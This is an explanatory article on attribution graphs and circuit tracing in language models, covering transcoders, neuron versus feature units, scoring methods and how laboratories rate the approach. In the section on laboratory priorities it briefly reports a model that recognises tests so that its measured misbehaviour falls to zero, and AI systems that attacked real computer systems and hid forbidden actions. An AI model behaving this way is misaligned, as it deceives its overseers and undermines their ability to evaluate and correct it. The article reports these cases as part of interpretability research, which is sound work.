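# Attribution graphs: tracing a language model's behaviour to a small set of internal features and testing whether they are necessary and sufficient

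## What an attribution graph is and what question it answers

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal causes of a single output from a language model, an AI system that writes by predicting one piece of text after another. Its nodes represent the pieces of the prompt, the internal features that were active while the model processed them, and the possible outputs. Each arrow has a number showing how strongly one node pushed another up or down. Researchers use the graph to answer a narrow question: which internal features led the model to this next word on this prompt, and by what route? The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity.

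### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

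$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}};\ \text{this and earlier positions})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention, in the upper line, is the only part that moves information between positions. Each attention head *h* does two separable jobs. It computes weights that set how much to take from each position, and it copies a transformed version of the information there. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a wide row of neurons, each of which sums its inputs and applies a nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called an output logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable.

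Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at any point is the sum of what earlier layers wrote, and we can separate the terms to see what each contributed. The nonlinear parts are harder to split. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced attribution graphs in their present form, freezes the attention patterns at the values the model computed on the prompt. The graph therefore shows what attention copied from one position to another, but not why attention went to that position. The paper treats the MLP layers differently because of a problem with neurons.

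### From neurons to features

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as the units of a causal diagram, even though they seem the natural choice. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. When Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

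If that is right, the readable units are mixtures of neurons. To find these mixtures, researchers train a second network on the activity of the first. The second network has many more units than it needs, and the training penalises it for using more than a few of them at once. The resulting units are called features. Each is active on few inputs, and many have a meaning that a person can put into words, such as "the word *digital*" or "the text is in the middle of an acronym".

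In autumn 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire challenged superposition. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the original evidence for it, now thinks, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread that evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the neurons of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given only a short written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make it fire, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to distinguish than closely related text. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, thinks at least some of this should transfer to the laboratories'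 closed models, but notes that nobody outside the laboratories can check.

Attribution graphs do not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the rest of their procedure also works with plain neurons. If neurons turn out to be readable, the method would improve, because the graph could be built directly from the model instead of from a second network that approximates it.

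### Why transcoders

The most common kind of second network is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the model's activity at one point from a handful of features. These features describe the model's state at that point. For example, the vector at a given token and layer might contain a lot of "legal language" and a little "past tense". A transcoder instead learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation.

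Transcoders make causes easier to trace. An autoencoder feature is typically a dense mixture of very many neurons. To measure how such a feature before an MLP layer affects another one after it, researchers have to follow the effect through all those neurons and their nonlinear functions, and Dunefsky and colleagues think there can be too many neurons for this to be feasible. Earlier researchers used gradient-based approximations instead, but the connections they measured held only for the input at hand. With transcoders, the path no longer runs through the neurons. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, which depends on the two features' weights and not on the prompt.

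Using transcoders instead of autoencoders does not seem to make features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, shuffled them, and judged each one without knowing where it came from. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. That difference is too small to be evidence that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but the test would have shown if they were much harder. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as autoencoders in the trade-off between using few features and preserving the model's predictions. The researchers lacked the computing power to search the training settings fully, so better-tuned autoencoders might have closed any gap in this trade-off.

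### One graph in words

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with an organisation that does not exist. They gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". Since the name is fictional, recall of a known acronym cannot explain the answer. The simplified graph has three main paths:

- "Digital" → features that promote a D in the right place → "say DAG" → the output "DAG"
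- "Analytics" → features that promote an A in the right place → "say DAG" → the output "DAG"
- "Group" → features that promote a G in the right place → "say DAG" → the output "DAG"

The paths also meet before the output. For example, a group of "say DA_" features depends on both "Digital" and "Analytics". Each group of features also has a direct arrow to the output, which represents information that attention copied there without passing through another MLP feature. Other features represent the context. Some are active inside acronyms in general and others just after an N that begins an acronym, and both kinds make the output more likely.

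The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph, although it supplies the N in the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word influenced the output by directing attention to the right positions. The graph doesn't show this effect because their method freezes attention patterns.

Making a picture this simple takes a good deal of human judgement. The box "Digital" stands for three features, which respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them into a supernode, which they treat as one unit, because all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with D. They tried to automate this grouping but found no procedure that covered all the cases they needed. They also wrote most of the labels by hand. The underlying graph is much harder to read, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows even after the researchers discard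 the weaker parts.

### A hypothesis about causes

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for the original model's MLP layers. Researchers correct the replacement on the chosen prompt until its outputs match the original's exactly. But different mechanisms can produce the same output, so this match doesn't show that the original model works the way the graph describes. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode therefore treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that other experiments have to validate.

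Researchers test this by intervening on the original model. They change a feature's activity, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the result with what the graph predicts. For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original value. Doing this to a word's features weakened the features for its initial letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activity of the "say DA_" group, as the graph predicts. This intervention is stronger than switching a feature off, because a negative value pushes against the answer as well as removing support for it. The researchers also kept the attention patterns fixed, as in the graph, so the test could not reveal an error in what the graph omits.

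Interventions can also support one part of a hypothesis and contradict another. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the features for the final digit 9, it answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which supports the separation between the pathways. The results don't support the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself, which fits 98 (9 + 9 = 18) but predicts 92 (6 + 6 = 12) rather than 91.

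All of these experiments suppress something, so they give evidence about whether the behaviour needs the chosen features (necessity). They don't show whether those features would be enough to produce it with everything else under test switched off (sufficiency). A graph can pass one test and fail the other.

### How the method developed

Researchers first found circuits, sets of connected parts that carry out a particular task, among the neurons of image models. In language models they mostly studied larger components. They patched the activity of a whole attention head or MLP layer from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the output changed accordingly. A well-known circuit from this period explains how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Ameisen and colleagues see this approach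 as limited because such large components do many unrelated jobs on other text.

Learned features provided finer units for circuits, and in 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues built the first detailed circuits from transcoder features. They started from one feature, found the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeated this step, working backwards towards the prompt. They used the method to re-examine, among other things, the GPT-2 circuit that handles years.

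Anthropic published two papers in March 2025. The first, *Circuit Tracing*, kept that procedure's core logic and added cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, and nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The second applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten investigations, on subjects such as planning and multi-step reasoning. On May 29, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of its fellowship programme, and a website where anyone could draw graphs for small open models.

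EleutherAI then rebuilt the method as its own library, and Goodfire built an internal version. Users of the public website had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint review. In that review, Lindsey and colleagues report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, but that in many cases the unexplained remainder takes up so much of a graph that they cannot trace the circuit they want.

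### How the laboratories rate it now

On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its goal. The team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks. It made the change partly because newer models show behaviour worth explaining, and partly because most existing techniques struggled with large models, long written reasoning and agentic behaviour (many steps of action in a complex environment).

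Two of their complaints raise basic problems for attribution graphs. The first is that sparse autoencoders leave an approximation error that shows no sign of going away, and Nanda and colleagues have found that transcoders have similar strengths and weaknesses. The second is that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate (self-repair), so an intervention may not show clearly what the disabled part did.

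Their favourite example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers derived a single direction from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple method. Nanda and colleagues still think circuit tracing "should be a standard tool" for anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders and can generate graphs easily. One commenter on the post objected to the whole line of reasoning, arguing that demanding results within ten years steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind most important science.

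In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) describes the old agenda of Anthropic's interpretability team, which was to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Attribution graphs belong to that agenda. The team now favours work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it has also taken up research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

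Lindsey gives reasons that are mostly about urgency and does not say that the old methods failed. Safety teams need interpretability now, to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it as it happens. Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable check, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic also had to investigate why AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often need to establish which factors in the context drove a decision. An attribution graph addresses that question for one token at a time, but these incidents can involve a long series of actions, and Nanda and colleagues found that most existing techniques struggle with such cases.

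## Choosing the behaviour, the measure and the units

Before computing an attribution graph, a researcher has to choose how to measure the behaviour and what the nodes will represent. The graph traces causes backwards from a number, so the measure must be a number that the model computes on a particular prompt. The nodes can represent either features from a second network or the model's own neurons.

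### Turning a behaviour into a number

The simplest measure to trace is a single token's logit. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues traced the logit for "basketball", to which their 18-layer model assigned a probability of 65%. Logits suit this method because freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation makes each logit a sum of positive and negative contributions from the features, input tokens and error nodes.

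A single logit can still mislead. The model turns its logits *z* into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability where it was, so a feature can raise the logit for "basketball" without making that answer more likely. The Jordan graph has a path that works partly like this. It starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises basketball, football and other sports together. A separate path, from features for Michael Jordan, raises basketball and lowers football. Subtracting one logit from the other separates the two paths:

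$$m = z_{\text{basketball}} - z_{\text{football}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{basketball}}}{p_{\text{football}}}$$

Subtracting the football logit from the basketball logit should cancel much of the "sport" path and leave the Jordan path. The right measure depends on the question. The basketball logit alone fits the question of why the model named basketball at all, and the difference fits the question of why it chose basketball over football. A set of features may be necessary for one measure and nearly irrelevant to the other, so a claim of necessity means little unless the researcher states the measure.

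Probability is the easiest measure to understand but the worst one to trace from, because near 0 and 1 it barely changes when the logits do. Suppose only two answers are possible. A logit difference of 2 gives the favoured answer a probability of 88%, a difference of 4 gives it 98%, and a difference of 6 gives it 99.8%. Switching off a feature that adds 2 to the difference lowers the probability by 38 percentage points if the difference starts at 2, but by less than 2 points if it starts at 6. Probability can therefore hide a real contribution when the model is very confident. It makes sense to trace with logits and then report how an intervention changed the probabilities.

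Sometimes there is no obvious alternative answer whose logit the researcher can subtract. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the sum of the five highest logits to trace how a model names state capitals. The researcher then doesn't have to guess what else the model might have written. But the sum also goes up when a feature raises the logits of wrong answers among the five.

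### What a contrast prompt adds

A contrast prompt is a near copy of the original prompt on which the model should answer differently. After "The parents" the verb should be "are", and after "The parent" it should be "is". Researchers can then score each unit by how much its activity changes between the two prompts, multiplied by how strongly that activity affects the measure:

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

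Here *v(x)* is the unit's activity on the original prompt, *v(x′)* is its activity on the contrast prompt, and the derivative is the rate at which the measure *m* changes with the unit's activity. A unit that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, so units that only indicate that a verb comes next drop out, leaving those that distinguish singular from plural.

Measuring the contrast between two prompts hides the features they share. Ameisen and colleagues mention features like "this is a math problem", which they consider boring but necessary to the model's arithmetic. A contrast between two sums would give such features a score near zero, even if the model would fail without them. The features that still score highly explain the difference between the two prompts. They may also be able to produce the behaviour on their own, depending on what a later test substitutes for everything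 else.

Contrast prompts also help find features that affect an answer by being inactive. An attribution graph omits these because it shows only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by pairing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active on at least one prompt of a pair.

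Building pairs requires a hypothesis about what matters, and Arora and colleagues point out that for many interesting behaviours nobody has one. Researchers can instead compare each unit's activity with zero, but this gives a score to every unit that supported the output, including the uninteresting ones.

### Why long behaviours fit badly

A graph starts from the output at one position. The acronym example works partly because "dag" is a single token in the model's vocabulary (a special token before it marks the capitals). If the model had spelled the letters out as three tokens, the researchers would have needed three graphs. From the second graph on, the first letter would already be in the prompt, and the model could read it there.

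The same thing happens on a larger scale when a model refuses, argues or carries out a plan over many steps. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, and much of the cause shifts from the model's internal activity to the text it has already written. These behaviours can also be worded in many ways. A refusal can begin with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", so the logit of any one of these measures the choice of phrase as well as the decision to refuse. The size of the graph is another obstacle, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

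Researchers usually find a single token at which the model could either show the behaviour or not, and end the prompt just before it. The resulting graph explains only that step. If the behaviour was determined earlier, the graph may show little more than how the model carried it out.

### The candidate units

Four kinds of unit are in common use, and they differ in what they stand in for and where they write:

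| Unit | What it stands in for | Where it writes | Part left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT feature (cross-layer transcoder) | the computation of MLP layers | its own layer and all later ones | yes |
| PLT feature (per-layer transcoder) | the computation of one MLP layer | its own layer | yes |
| Autoencoder feature | the model's state at one point | the same point | yes |
| MLP neuron | nothing; it is part of the model | its own layer | no |

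Because autoencoder features describe only the model's state, the serious competition for tracing is between the two kinds of transcoder and the neurons.

### How a cross-layer transcoder works

A CLT has one group of features for each layer of the original model. At layer ℓ, an encoder reads the residual stream **x** and computes how active each feature is:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

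Each row of the encoder matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> is the pattern that one feature looks for. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, so weak matches vanish. The decoder then rebuilds the MLP output of layer ℓ from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

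The matrix inside the sum holds what the features at layer ℓ′ write to layer ℓ. A PLT keeps only the term where ℓ′ equals ℓ. Training adjusts all the matrices to minimise the sum of two penalties:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\| \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

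The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the rebuilt MLP output and the real one, **y**. The second part penalises activity, multiplying each feature's activation by the combined length of its decoder vectors so that training can't reduce the penalty by pairing tiny activations with huge decoder weights. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of the active features. The constant *c* sets how quickly the function levels off. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

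### How accurate the transcoders are

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher error, 21.7%, even with 30 million features and 235 active per token.

When the 10-million-feature CLT replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This is a severe test, because small errors in early layers feed into all the later ones and add up. The researchers also kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out trivial continuations, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Attribution graphs prevent errors from building up by adding the part the CLT misses back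 on each prompt, as error nodes. But the causes of those nodes are unknown, so tracing can stop at any of them.

CLTs did better than PLTs on all the feature measures in this comparison, but their clearest advantage is that their graphs have shorter paths. On one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Models often strengthen the same information over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph showed this as a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to read, and there are fewer places for a missing feature to break them. On another prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens with the CLT and 37% with PLTs, and the rest came from error nodes. However, a CLT feature can skip layers that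 the original model used, so a short path may leave out steps.

### What they cost

A CLT needs far more decoder weights than PLTs with the same number of features. The 18-layer model has 17 layers with an MLP, which means 17 decoder matrices for the PLTs and 153 for the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the training cost for two open models from Google's Gemma 2 family:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Time on one H100 chip |
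|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 hours |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 hours |

The times assume that the chip runs at half its peak speed. A laboratory needs to do this training only once per model and can then draw any number of graphs. For the same budget, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures and about equal on others, since a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given quality. They still expect PLTs to produce interesting results for groups that find them easier to build.

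Open tools have since made the smaller end of this range feasible for universities. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features for Meta's open model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. They compressed the model's recorded activity from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 accounted for 70–80% of the variation in the MLP outputs. They still list the resources required among the main limitations.

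### Neurons under the same test

Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so transcoders are worth using only if neurons are worse in some other way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting every neuron below a fixed activation level to zero and building graphs from the rest. They found that both kinds of transcoder did much better. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison should have kept the tracing procedure the same and only replaced the CLT features with neurons. A threshold removes every weakly active neuron before tracing begins, including any that strongly affect the output.

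They ran a fuller comparison of their own, against autoencoder features rather than CLTs. They tested subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates. Some were as simple as "The parents". Others put a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". The measure was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

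For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts to score the units and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then tested this set on 40 new pairs. Circuit faithfulness was the share of the logit difference that remained when they replaced every unit outside the set with its average value (1 is ideal). Circuit completeness was the share that remained when they replaced the units in the set instead (0 is ideal). They replaced only units of the kind under test, so in the neuron experiments the attention heads kept working normally.

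Much of the earlier pessimism about neurons turned out to depend on where researchers had looked. In a model like Llama, an MLP layer first computes a long list of neuron activations *h* and then combines them into its output:

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i h_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

Each neuron *i* adds a fixed vector **w**, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the output **y** as neurons, although each entry mixes contributions from all the actual neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations *h* instead, they needed sets about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts separately on each activation but not on the entries of **y**, and so makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with individual neurons.

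### A better way to score the units

Even so, autoencoder features still did somewhat better than neurons. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed the scoring method.

They had started with integrated gradients, a common method that moves a unit's activity in small steps from its contrast value to its original value and averages the derivative along the way:

$$\text{IG}(v) \approx \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v = v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}$$

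Here Δ*v* is the difference between the two values. With ten steps, this takes ten backward passes through the model, which compute the derivatives, and the result can be noisy in deep networks.

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs one pass. It comes from *RelP* (2025), by Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, although Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time. The aim is to predict what would happen if a researcher copied a unit's activity from one prompt's run into another's, without having to do this for every unit. The formula looks almost the same as before:

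$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{rep}}}{\partial v}$$

The derivative now comes from a simplified model that gives the same outputs on this prompt. This model treats the nonlinear parts as constants, namely the attention weights, the normalisation and the curved part of each neuron's activation function.

One nonlinearity remains after all this freezing. In Llama, each neuron's activation is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input. If the input doubles, the product quadruples, so an ordinary derivative overstates the input's effect by a factor of two. RelP therefore halves the derivative at each such product (the "half rule"), so that the scores at each layer add up to the same total.

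Arora and colleagues used RelP to reach near-perfect circuit faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons, averaged over the four templates. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting. Autoencoder features gained little from it, and in one case nothing, so the neurons caught up. When the researchers scored without contrast prompts, they needed considerably smaller sets of neurons than of the alternatives. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

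RelP scores from different papers can measure different things, depending on which prompt the derivative was taken on. Arora and colleagues took it on the original prompt, so their score approximates the loss from putting a unit's contrast activity into the original run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same freezing rules but takes the derivative on the contrast prompt, so its score approximates the gain from putting the unit's original activity into the contrast run, which is closer to measuring sufficiency.

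These results show that neurons can match autoencoder features on a simple, well-defined grammatical choice. Arora and colleagues did not run this test on CLTs, so we can't conclude that neurons match those too. They also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The dispute over neurons

Several attempts to settle whether single neurons are readable appeared in autumn 2026. Cammarata made the boldest estimate, based on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

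Tigges and colleagues found that weak activity mattered relatively little in the model they studied. Neurons had most of their influence when their activity was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. The researchers also had a judge model simulate a neuron's activity from its written description alone. Switching the neuron off and putting the simulated activity in its place repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is more relevant to circuits than predicting when a neuron fires, because it checks whether the description captures something the rest of the model uses.

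inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the sparsity figures came from a single model, and repeated the measurement on 23. With the same allowance of a 2.9% rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's own figure also looks less striking on a full count. It left out a group of neurons that is always on. Including them, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%.

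The 286,000 figure is the number of neurons that keeps a large model's predictions nearly intact on general text. It is consistent with the figure of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because a few hundred neurons can account for one logit difference on one kind of sentence. The smaller number is the relevant one for an attribution graph, provided that the researcher has chosen a narrow measure.

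The tendency of neurons to respond to unrelated things may also be less of a problem in a graph of a single prompt. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts *at the same time* in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. What a neuron writes also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained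 on labelled examples.

### The case for learned features

The theoretical argument for a second network is still sound where its assumption holds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which one number stores two features that are rarely active together, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. If the features are rare enough, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity can recover both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout misses at least half the variation in each. Cammarata's poles would handle this case, since they treat the two signs separately. When many features have overlapping directions, separating the signs is no longer enough, and a trained encoder could in principle find features that no single neuron shows.

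It is harder to establish whether trained encoders do so in practice. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that the features belong to the model. Learned features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger CLTs seemed to make the problem worse.

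The neuron results also have a gap. According to testingthewaters, interpretability was meant to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A low average loss on ordinary text and a high score on templated grammar are weak evidence of how a model behaves in such situations.

### Which unit to choose

Neurons and RelP are a reasonable starting point for an open model with no trained transcoders. They require no extra training, and because neurons are part of the model itself, switching one off doesn't depend on how well a second network approximates the model. This makes neurons especially suitable for testing whether a set is necessary and sufficient. The drawbacks are that the set is larger and takes more work to label.

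A good CLT is better for exploring an unfamiliar behaviour, because its short, readable graph helps people form a hypothesis. PLTs suit a smaller engineering budget, or a question about which layer did what, since their features don't skip layers. Choosing between CLT features and neurons would be easier if someone tested both on one model with the same scoring method and the same ablation test, as Arora and colleagues did for autoencoders.

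## Computing the graph and reducing it to a small set of features

Once a researcher has chosen a prompt, a measure and a kind of unit, software can compute the attribution graph without further human decisions. The graph is far too large to read, so researchers reduce it to a few features that people can name and test. Most of the judgement goes into this step, and different ways of doing it can produce quite different explanations.

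### The local replacement model

The calculation needs a version of the model in which one feature's effect on another has a single exact value. To build it, researchers run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer, the attention patterns, and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep it at a steady scale). They then rebuild the model for that prompt:

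1. Transcoder features replace the MLP layers.
2. At every layer and token position, a fixed error term supplies the difference between the recorded MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it.
3. The attention patterns and normalisation denominators stay at their recorded values.

Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model. It reproduces the original model's activity and logits exactly on this prompt because the error terms make up for the transcoders' errors, but the same error terms would be wrong for any other prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and departs from it further away.

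The rebuilt model is almost linear because attention patterns and denominators are constants and the transcoders bypass the neurons' nonlinear functions. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that each feature applies to its own input. The steps between one feature's output and another's input are only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the first feature's contribution to the second can be calculated exactly.

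### Nodes and arrows

The graph has four types of node:

| Node | What it represents | What it writes | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | one token of the prompt | the token's embedding | nothing |
| Feature | one feature active at one position | its activation times its decoder vectors | the pattern in its encoder |
| Error | what the transcoder missed at one layer and position | the missing part of the MLP output | nothing |
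| Output | one possible next token | nothing | the token's output vector, minus the average over the vocabulary |

A feature that is active at three positions appears as three nodes. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming arrows, so every chain of causes starts at one or the other.

A feature that raises every logit equally contributes nothing, because of the subtraction for output nodes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. The library traces enough of the most likely next tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. Users can also trace another function of the logits, such as the difference between the logits of two answers.

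The strength of the arrow from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation multiplied by a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight is the amount by which the target's input would rise if the source's activation rose by one. For a cross-layer transcoder it is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(\mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; \mathbf{e}_t$$

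Here **d** is the vector the source writes at layer ℓ, and **e** is the pattern the target reads. The matrix *J* describes how a change at the source's position and layer ℓ reaches the target. It adds up every linear route, including those that stay in the residual stream and those where attention heads copy information to another position. The sum over ℓ stops before the target's layer because the target can't read anything written later. For a token or error node, the embedding or error vector replaces the activation and decoder vectors.

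A feature's incoming arrows add up to its input before the threshold, *h*:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The arrows into a feature add up to its whole input, apart from any encoder bias, which is a constant that belongs to no node. This is because the residual stream is a sum of contributions from tokens, features and error terms, some of them copied from other positions. Measuring how well the feature's pattern matches the whole sum gives the same number as measuring its match with each part and adding the results. The part of the input that comes from error nodes has no further explanation.

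The software computes all the arrows into a target node with a single backward pass, because computing each arrow separately would be slow. It starts the pass by placing the node's reading pattern at the point where the node reads the stream, and it blocks derivatives from passing through the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators. The pass shows how the target's input would respond to a change at any earlier point. Multiplying that response by what each earlier node wrote gives the arrows. The software then repeats this for the next target.

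The computation required grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, computed graphs for open Qwen3 models in times ranging from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. They limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. The software can find these without computing the whole graph by starting at the outputs and repeatedly choosing the most influential nodes it has not yet traced.

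### A worked example with invented numbers

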